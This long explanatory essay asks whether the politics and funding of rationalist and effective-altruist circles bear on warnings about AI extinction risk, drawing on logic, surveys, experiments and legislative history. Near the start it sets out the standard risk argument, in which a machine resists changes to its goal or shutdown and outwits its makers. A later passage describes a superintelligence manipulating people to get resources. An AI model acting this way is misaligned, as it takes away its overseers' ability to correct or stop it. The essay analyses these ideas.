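Defenders of the warning about AI argue that its truth doesn't depend on the politics of the people who issued it, so even opponents of transhumanism can accept it, as Steve Bannon does. Superintelligent machines would be just as safe or dangerous if Thiel had never donated to MIRI and Bostrom had never joined the extropians' mailing list.

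This reply is strong because the usual argument for AI risk contains no political premise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks it into five steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. A machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. If it can also improve its own intelligence, it might soon become far more capable than its makers. When they notice that its goal is not quite what they intended, it will resist their attempts to change the goal or switch it off. By then it may be able to outwit them.

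Someone can accept all five steps without wanting to live forever, settle space or create trillions of future people. Brennan points out that some effective altruists accept the argument about AI while rejecting transhumanism. Someone who rejects a step has to give a reason that concerns machines.

### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief solely by its origin. Maarten Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, discusses Nazi Germany's bans on smoking in some places. People would have discovered that smoking is harmful even if the Nazi party had never existed, so the history of the bans is no argument for cigarettes. Palomar College's *The Ad Hominem Family*, a guide for logic students, places guilt by association in the same group of errors. Rejecting the fear of AI because neoreactionaries read some of the same blogs would be an example of guilt by association.

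Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a bad origin seldom refutes a belief. Suppose a man believes something because he wants it to be true, or because he read it on a magic eight-ball, a fortune-telling toy. Both are unreliable ways to form beliefs. But the toy's answers to yes-or-no questions are right half the time, so they are no reason to believe the opposite. To infer that a belief is probably false, a critic has to show that it came from an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare.

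The figure of one half applies only when yes and no are equally likely. If the toy predicts that an asteroid will destroy London tomorrow, the chance of that happening is as tiny as it was before. Someone who decides that the rationalists' warning is worthless should therefore believe what they would have believed about AI without it. For many people, that means believing the danger is very small.

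Klement also identifies a case where it is legitimate to attack a belief's origin. People sometimes argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. A critic can then offer another explanation, such as pressure to conform. MIRI's staff made a similar argument in 2011, when they answered Karnofsky's doubts by citing the support of Thiel and Tallinn. If an advocate cites the number of worried researchers as evidence, a critic can fairly ask who trained and paid them.

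### Judging an argument and judging a witness

The rationalists have their own account of when a speaker's identity matters. In his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should trust the geologist far more. But if both give equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, the geologist's advantage almost disappears.

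Yudkowsky explains this with a causal chain. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who see that evidence come to believe the claim. Someone who has examined the evidence directly therefore learns almost nothing more from the experts' opinion. In probability notation, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). By the same reasoning, a speaker's politics and donors stop mattering once a listener fully understands the argument.

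MIRI used this reasoning against the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who had criticised fears of superintelligence in a 2016 talk. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) sorted his points into 11 about the argument itself and 11 "outside-view" objections, which include how the argument's supporters look to other people. MIRI compared two people who look like cranks, one predicting without good arguments that UFOs will land in Greenland and the other predicting human-level AI with good arguments. MIRI argued that a listener who has heard them out can mostly ignore how they look.

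Yudkowsky admits that the principle works only if the listener can follow the argument, and that an expert is more likely than an amateur to know about evidence on the other side. Robin Hanson commented that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them, and Yudkowsky agreed. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), he advised readers to distrust people with untrustworthy motives "if they cannot present arguments independent of their own authority".

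Most people will run into the first of these limits. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), calls a statement "exoteric" if a layperson can check it and "esoteric" if not. The argument about AI contains both kinds. Anyone can see that a machine cannot finish its task once someone switches it off, but very few people can judge how quickly an AI could redesign itself, or whether training gives it lasting goals.

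The experts' own dispute is mostly about the second kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about current technology. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

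This supports the claim that the dispute is not really about politics or values, at least among one podcast's guests. (The researchers analysed what the guests said, which may differ from what convinced them.) But forecasts about AI are hard for an outsider to check, so most people have to take part of the argument on trust, and for that part the speaker's reliability and motives matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

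### How much a biased warning is worth

An invented example shows how bias can weaken a warning as evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so a listener who has heard no warning should give each a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A committed community that has long expected a disaster warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous technologies and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore issues 630 warnings, of which 90 are correct and 540 are false. A warning from this community should raise the listener's estimate from 10 per cent to only about 14 per cent.

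An outsider with nothing at stake warns about a dangerous technology with probability 0.5 and about a harmless one with probability 0.1. Among 100 dangerous technologies and 900 harmless ones, that produces 50 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning from the outsider raises the estimated probability of danger to about 36 per cent. The outsider misses half of the dangers but is five times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a harmless one, while the community is only one and a half times as likely. These multiples are called likelihood ratios, and they determine how much a warning should change a listener's estimate.

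The community's bias makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. Even if the community raised the alarm about everything, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. It would fall only if the community were anti-reliable in Klement's sense. If the community had a 60 per cent chance of warning about a real danger and a 90 per cent chance of warning about a false one, for example, a warning would lower the estimate to about 7 per cent. Critics of the rationalists have given reasons to think they are biased, but no reason to think they are more likely to warn about AI if it is safe than if it is dangerous.

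Discovering a bias can still justify a large change of mind. Suppose a listener started with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of danger and assumed that the community warned about only a tenth of harmless technologies. After the warning, the listener would have raised the estimate to 50 per cent, and should lower it to 14 per cent on learning the true figure. An exposé of a group's donors can justify such a fall, but it cannot take the estimate below the original 10 per cent.

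Nobody knows the real figures for the rationalists or for anyone else. People also start from very different estimates of the danger, and the calculation cannot show which estimate is right.

### Turing, Wiener, Hinton and Bengio

Because an outsider's warning can be much stronger evidence, defenders often cite famous scientists who did not come from these movements. How much their agreement adds depends on how independent they are. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman shows that a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 per cent of the time also adds nothing, if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right.

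In the invented example, an independent outsider who confirmed the community's warning would raise the estimate from 14 to about 45 per cent, while one who merely repeated it would leave the estimate unchanged. Barnett proposes a similar test, under which two people's shared belief counts only once if one could have been certain in advance that they would agree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. If followers chose their guru carefully, for instance, their loyalty is some evidence that he is reliable.

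According to Goldman, a second witness adds weight either by reaching the conclusion by a separate route or by testing the first witness's reasons in a way that could have led to rejecting them.

The extropians inherited the fear of thinking machines from earlier scientists and from fiction. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He also mentioned *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interfere with must be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Both men died more than 20 years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so they cannot have got the fear from the extropians. But neither had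 seen anything like modern AI, so their warnings are weak evidence about how dangerous it is.

Hinton and Bengio know the technology far better but are less independent of the movements. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he had no obvious financial reason to describe his life's work as a threat. He also argued from his own research that many copies of a digital model can share whatever each of them learns, which human brains cannot do. However, he had known people close to the movements for years, including Sutskever, and MIRI was already citing him in 2017 as one of ten respected researchers whose names made its side look good. The same list included Sutskever and Shane Legg, whose company DeepMind had found an early investor through Yudkowsky's circle, so the ten were not all independent.

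Bengio has described in most detail how he came to take AI risk seriously. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he had read several books and talked to people about AI safety but had not taken the arguments seriously. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT that progress was much faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and he began to fear that his children and grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. TIME reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

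This fits Goldman's second way of adding weight. Bengio heard the movements' reasons, resisted them for years and accepted them when he saw new evidence. The movements' donors have also supported him. Open Philanthropy began funding safety research at his Montreal institute in 2017, and Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute helped to fund LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. The first grant came more than five years before his public warnings, so it evidently did not prompt them, but he is now more closely connected to these donors than he was when he changed his mind. His fear for his family suggests that he is sincere, but it could also lead him to overestimate the danger.

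Signatures on a joint statement are less informative than an account like Bengio's. Obsolete, a publication about AI, notes that Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, followed by Altman and the heads of other AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, organised the statement. Some of the later signatories may have trusted the names at the top instead of forming their own view.

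Testimony from experts who are less worried also counts. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio calls him a friend and says they have often debated the subject. LeCun worked for Meta for most of that time, so his independence can also be questioned. If his reassurance is as informative as one outsider's warning in the invented example, the two cancel out and the estimate returns to 10 per cent.

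### Arguments about motives

*Examining Popular Arguments* also analyses the claim that talk of extinction serves technology companies, as part of its reply to the complaint that such talk distracts from present harms. One version of the claim is that fear of extinction gives technology executives too much influence over policy.

The paper accepts that executives are prominent in debates about AI, but attributes this to the money and power they already had. It adds that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, so a company that exaggerated the dangers of its own would be unusual. It finds little support for the complaint about distraction, but allows that some distraction could occur.

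One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. That is a reason to check the paper's examples, many of which come from news reports, but not to reject its reasoning, which anyone can inspect. The complaint is about where people direct their attention, so even if it were entirely correct, it would not mean that AI is safe. The same applies to the Trump administration's charge of regulatory capture.

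Some critics do address the danger itself. One argument is that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, so people would have many chances to stop it. A counterargument is that it could probably get what it needed by trading on financial markets or manipulating people. Either side could be right, and the motives of the people arguing don't help settle which.

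### Which questions people study

A community can mislead people even if every argument it publishes is honest, because it also decides which arguments to look for. Goldman warns that a field may overlook important evidence if it excludes certain viewpoints, and that researchers competing for funds may overstate their findings to outsiders. Laypeople have great difficulty detecting either problem, because the experts they would normally ask belong to the same field.

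*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case of this. In the early and mid-2000s, some writers expected a "fast take-off", in which AI would go from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly, but they had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower change. When other people later published such arguments, some readers became much more sympathetic to them. A careful reader in 2005 could have checked every published argument and still been too confident of a fast take-off, because the best objections had not yet been made.

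The arguments for worrying about AI have also multiplied. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists several and treats their number as weak evidence against their quality. One strong argument is enough, and people who are already sure of a conclusion can easily invent weak ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments* found that critics of the case for AI risk mostly wrote for newspapers, blogs and social media, and that hardly any had developed their arguments rigorously in academic publications. Some may have thought the idea too silly to deserve the effort. But the movements' donors were also paying people to study how AI could cause a catastrophe, and few donors had a similar interest in paying people to show that it would not. Readers can judge an argument apart from its holders only if someone has made it, so the reply does not answer the objection that funding affects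 which arguments get developed.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Values also affect estimates of the danger because they shape the definition of existential risk. In his 2002 paper on the subject, Bostrom included futures in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. Hawley would probably call such a future a success. The two men could agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe.

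*Examining Popular Arguments* avoids most of this problem by using the term only for human extinction, which almost everyone opposes. On that definition, Brennan has good reason to say that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change will depend on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

Values matter again when people decide how much risk to accept. Two people might both estimate a 5 per cent chance of extinction. One hopes a superintelligence will cure ageing in time to save her life, and might think the risk worth taking. The other believes people should not live forever, so he would be risking everyone's life for a benefit he does not want.

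## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

The political ties of rationalists and effective altruists could make people less afraid of AI, even if those ties have no bearing on how dangerous AI is. For the movements' reputation to have this effect, a person would have to know of them, dislike them, associate them with the warnings about AI, and take those warnings less seriously as a result. American surveys measure the first two steps fairly well, at least up to early 2025. Hardly anyone has studied the third, and the most relevant experiments on the fourth are about other subjects.

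### Who has heard of effective altruism

Most of the figures come from Rethink Priorities, which also ran the movement's 2019 survey of its members. For *Pulse 2024*, it surveyed 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024. It surveyed about 5,600 more between February and April 2025.

In both waves, 12 per cent of respondents claimed to have heard of effective altruism. That is a large overestimate, because 8 per cent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. The researchers therefore asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words, and rejected answers copied from websites. Only 1 to 2 per cent gave an explanation that alluded to the movement's main ideas.

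The movement's leading thinkers are no better known. About as many people claimed to recognise Bostrom or MacAskill as claimed to recognise a made-up person, and fewer claimed to know the word "longtermism" than the invented term. Many more had heard of Bankman-Fried (20 per cent in 2025), Altman (18 per cent) and OpenAI (62 per cent), presumably for reasons that had little to do with the movement.

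The collapse of FTX does not seem to have made effective altruism much more familiar. Seven months before the collapse, 19 per cent of 6,130 Americans surveyed for Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* claimed to know the term. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about 16 per cent claimed to know it in a survey after the scandal. The post also reports that strict checks reduced the earlier figure to 2.6 per cent.

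Rethink Priorities has close ties to the movement. It conducted an earlier survey of students with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and organisers use its results to plan recruitment. A Dutch organiser commented on its 2025 results that the low awareness figures had prompted their group to put more effort into reaching new audiences. The finding that almost nobody has heard of the movement is still credible, because a pollster that wanted to flatter the movement would be unlikely to report it.

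National averages are a poor guide to the small groups that have the most influence on policy. The researchers thought that awareness at elite American universities could average more than 10 per cent, and it is probably higher still among journalists and congressional staff who work on AI.

### How people feel about it

Most people who know of effective altruism like it. In 2025, between 65 and 70 per cent of them felt positive about it and between 20 and 28 per cent felt negative. These shares are rough because few survey respondents knew of it. In 2024 only 73 did, and nine of them mentioned FTX when explaining the term. All nine felt negative about effective altruism, and they made up more than half of the respondents with negative views.

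These figures limit how much the movement's reputation could have reduced public concern about AI by early 2025. If 2 per cent of adults knew of effective altruism and 28 per cent of those disliked it, only about one adult in 180 disliked it. Even if all of them had dismissed the danger of AI for that reason, national poll results would barely have changed.

Rethink Priorities also asked everyone else for their reaction to a short description of effective altruism. In 2025, 57 per cent responded positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent responded negatively. The pollster's sympathies matter more here because the responses depend on its description, which began by saying that effective altruists use "reasoning and evidence" to find the best ways of doing good, and mentioned AI only in its last words. A description based on the memo that circulated in the White House would have drawn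 a different response.

Republicans were already less receptive than Democrats. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who responded positively to the description fell from 59 to 50 per cent among Republicans and from 73 to 67 per cent among Democrats. Republicans may therefore have been open to the administration's campaign against effective altruism, though even among them only 10 per cent responded negatively to the description.

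No pollster appears to have published a survey of attitudes to effective altruism since that campaign began in September 2026, so the awareness figures could be badly out of date. As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of Americans now know of the movement and half of those dislike it, a tenth of the public could be discounting warnings about AI for that reason, which would be enough to matter.

### Separating AI safety from the philosophy

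People can dislike a philosophy and still approve of the work it inspired. Rethink Priorities found signs of this when it asked about 1,200 British adults to rate several causes and ideas, each briefly described, on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, while longtermism came last with 4.75. In another study, about 2,100 Americans picked their least favourite of nine terms, and they picked longtermism most often.

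Participants rated the items side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences. These studies also did not examine whether people would like AI safety less after learning that longtermists had done much to promote it.

There seems to be no survey that asks people whom they associate with warnings about AI. Many would probably name a film or the technology executives they see on television. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver from Minnesota explains the fear by recalling *The Terminator*, in which robots return from the future to kill people. People can have seen that film without having any opinion of effective altruism.

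People can distrust the messengers and still fear AI. In October 2026, Data for Progress, a polling firm, and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. Yet at least 60 per cent in each state, including a majority of Republicans, agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. An advocacy group's poll needs some caution, but many voters seem to share Bannon's distrust and fear.

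### Experiments on who delivers the message

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the question. It recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each participant's mind in three rounds of conversation.

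Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models can be biased in no particular direction and that companies try to correct this. The other two read that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the party they opposed. One of these two groups also read about Altman's possible political affiliations and saw a picture of him with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

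Among people who saw the blank screen, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw Altman's picture, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28 per cent reduction in persuasion. The plainer warning reduced persuasion by 23 per cent, so the information about Altman seems to have added little. People who had seen the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more.

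The picture of Altman showed only that two people had met, and critics of the AI safety movement often use the same kind of evidence. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that political ties could also make Americans harder to persuade about AI risk. But ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect, even though participants heard from a single source and read the warning just beforehand. People who follow the news may hear about AI from Hinton, Bannon and the Pope, and can still listen to them even if they discount effective altruists.

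Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that attributing a text about AI to a scientist or to a news outlet made almost no difference to how people responded. They gave 2,142 Americans either a favourable or an unfavourable text about AI's effect on the environment and compared the results with a group that read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text lowered opinions of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. Of the many things they measured, the source significantly affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI.

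This result transfers poorly to the dispute over effective altruism, because neither source had a political label. Most people have no quarrel with scientists or journalists as groups, so they had little reason to treat the two differently. Together, the two experiments suggest that people pay little attention to a messenger's identity unless they have a reason to see the messenger as an opponent. If so, the Trump administration's attack on effective altruists could change more minds than their obscure history on the extropian mailing list.

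In a Chinese experiment in April 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) showed 635 adults a mock post from the social network Weibo about a visible or an invisible risk of AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Zhang measured how credible people found the information, how much they feared AI, and whether their trust in AI and in science had changed.

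Zhang's published description of the data gives the design but no results. Even with results, the study would reveal little about political ties in the United States, since none of the six sources belonged to a political movement. It does include AI companies, so it is relevant to whether people distrust warnings from firms with something to gain. But with 12 combinations of risk and source, each group had only about 53 people, enough to detect only large differences.

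In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities found that American women were more worried about AI than men were. This is an indirect clue that audiences don't mainly trust people like themselves, since most of the best-known people warning about extinction are men.

### What happens when people hear about extinction

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

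The average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change because respondents chose from seven broad ranges, and the middle respondent moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

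The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question. People who chose to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* started at 50 per cent, though the Harvard question also told them to assume that outsiders would do little to restrain AI companies. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after listening to Soares, and the study's two authors were the speaker and the moderator. No comparison group heard the same argument from someone outside the movement. At most, the study shows that a speaker openly connected with MIRI can still persuade an audience that is willing to listen.

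Some campaigners think the message is a bigger obstacle than the messenger. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. The themes were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. The researchers wanted to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician.

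Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. The existential risk messages came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

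If they are right, it would be hard to mobilise people with the warning even if it came from a source with no political history. But the test measured which messages people preferred, not what they believed. Someone might think extinction quite likely and still find a message about their children more moving. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, so they are not opponents of the warning. The finding predates the events that moved opinion in 2026.

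In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe. Such headlines can therefore affect belief even if they have only a weak effect on mobilisation.

### Concern and party since 2023

Americans became more worried about AI between 2023 and 2025, but most still worried little or not at all. In early 2025, 37 per cent told Rethink Priorities that they worried "Only a little bit" and 19 per cent "Not at all". Opinion then turned more clearly against AI. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, and that young adults had become especially sceptical. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while only 17 per cent expected a positive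 one.

Fear of extinction was common by autumn, though estimates of how common depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In October, respondents to a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos rated the size of the risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction and 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The Quinnipiac and October results on extinction are compatible, since a person can be concerned about a danger without thinking it very likely.

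Most people also wanted the industry to be more careful. In a September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think AI would be highly risky for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults that month, in which 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans held that view. If the movements' political ties were turning one party against warnings about AI risk, a larger gap should have appeared.

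A year later the differences looked much bigger. In the October 2026 poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. Sixty-three per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published that month, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so.

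The polls asked different questions, so they don't establish that the administration's campaign against effective altruism widened the partisan gap. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to agree that AI posed a significant danger when Rethink Priorities asked in early 2025. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, whose beliefs about AI's economic effects also followed existing political divisions. Measuring how much the gap has grown would require a poll that asked the same question before and after September 2026.

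Even if the increase is real, it could have a simpler cause. Trump called the warnings a hoax and opposed a slowdown, so loyal Republicans could follow his lead without having heard of effective altruism. Democrats who distrust Trump might likewise have become more worried.

Most Republicans did not follow Trump, at least at first. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after his remark. Among Republicans, 73 per cent said they prioritised safety in AI and 18 per cent innovation. Among Democrats, 80 per cent chose safety. Only 40 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, about half as many as approved of his presidency overall, and most of the rest were unsure. In the Associated Press poll in October, most people in both parties still thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control.

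### The experiment that would settle the question

An experiment could separate the effect of the ties from everything else that happened in 2026, which polls cannot do. Researchers would give a large, representative sample the same short argument that AI might cause human extinction, and randomly vary what people learned about its author. One group would read only that she was a computer scientist. A second would also read that effective altruist donors paid her salary, and a third that she first came across the idea on a libertarian transhumanist mailing list. A fourth would read something unflattering but not political, such as that one of her earlier forecasts was wrong, which would help show whether people were reacting to politics or to any criticism.

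Two more groups would read no argument, with one learning about the movements' ties and the other reading nothing. Comparing them would show whether an exposé changes what people already believe. The researchers could also tell some Republicans and Democrats about Moskovitz's gifts to Biden's campaign and others about Thiel's gifts to MIRI. If political hostility caused the effect, participants from each party should react more strongly to the other side's donor.

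The researchers would need to ask separately about the likelihood of extinction and support for regulation, because a person could accept the warning and still distrust the people proposing the rules. They would need to ask again several weeks later, since people often remember an argument after forgetting who made it. They should also ask participants what they thought of the author, to check that the description had made some of them dislike her.

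Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and it would have to be large. ChatGPT shifted opinions by about 0.84 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but a short text would probably shift them less. If the text shifted them by 0.3, and an unwelcome political tie reduced that by 28 per cent, as in the chatbot study, the groups would differ by only 0.084 of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, or somewhat fewer if they also measured everyone's opinions beforehand.

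## What lawmakers and governments did

Government decisions are a less precise test than that experiment would be, but they have actually happened. For each law or order on advanced AI, one can ask whether opponents brought up its supporters' political ties, who made the decision, what reasons they gave and what happened next. An attack on those ties was a reason for the decision only if it could have changed someone's mind. If the decision-makers had already taken a position, or had other grounds for it, the attack was probably rhetoric.

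### Britain's summit and institute

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. His government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce's advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with long-standing ties to effective altruists.

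Opponents did raise the ties. Politico reported in September on the movement's links to Sunak's advisers. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. They complained that technology companies had too much influence over the agenda and that it favored speculative dangers over harms to workers, so they were objecting more to corporate access than to the movement's philosophy.

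Sunak went ahead with the summit. In a speech that October, he cited the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but said people did not need to worry about it yet. He also argued that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own AI. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models with the companies' agreement.

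The networks probably had more influence on this decision than on any other, but Sunak also wanted to make Britain a centre of the AI industry, and the companies had little reason to resist a summit that placed no legal duties on them. Labour could easily have closed the institute after winning power in 2024, but kept it. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security.

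### California's two bills

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, met much stronger opposition because it would have imposed legal duties. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to draft and promote it.

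Some opponents of the bill attacked its sponsor's ties. Pirate Wires reported in July 2024 that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that might profit by selling safety tests. He then gave up his shares. Others, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, objected to the bill itself. Investors warned that the threat of lawsuits would stop developers from releasing open models. Zoe Lofgren, a senior California Democrat in Congress, objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical catastrophes while largely ignoring known harms such as discrimination.

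Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that because it regulated models by size, it could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention effective altruism. He had also said that month that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry. Lobbying by companies and prominent Democrats is therefore a more likely cause of the veto than the sponsor's ties.

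Later events support this explanation. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's rules on shutdown and liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

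Wiener had not distanced himself from the movement between the two bills. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was no longer a sponsor, but Nick Beckstead, who once ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, had co-founded a new sponsor, the Secure AI Project. If these ties had caused the first bill to fail, they should have hurt the second as well. The obvious difference between the bills is how much they required of companies.

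Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture. The accusation came too late to affect Newsom's decision, but it may have been meant to influence the next one.

### The Senate's vote on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters said that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the measure by tying it to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the bill.

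The ties played little part in this debate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped lead the final effort against the measure, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties defended states' right to make their own laws. AI safety groups also lobbied against the measure, but they were a small part of a large coalition.

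The vote shows that even a Republican Senate can reject a measure despite industry lobbying and fear of China. But the margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the measure once it was clearly going to fail. The push against state AI laws continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

### Trump's directives of June 2026

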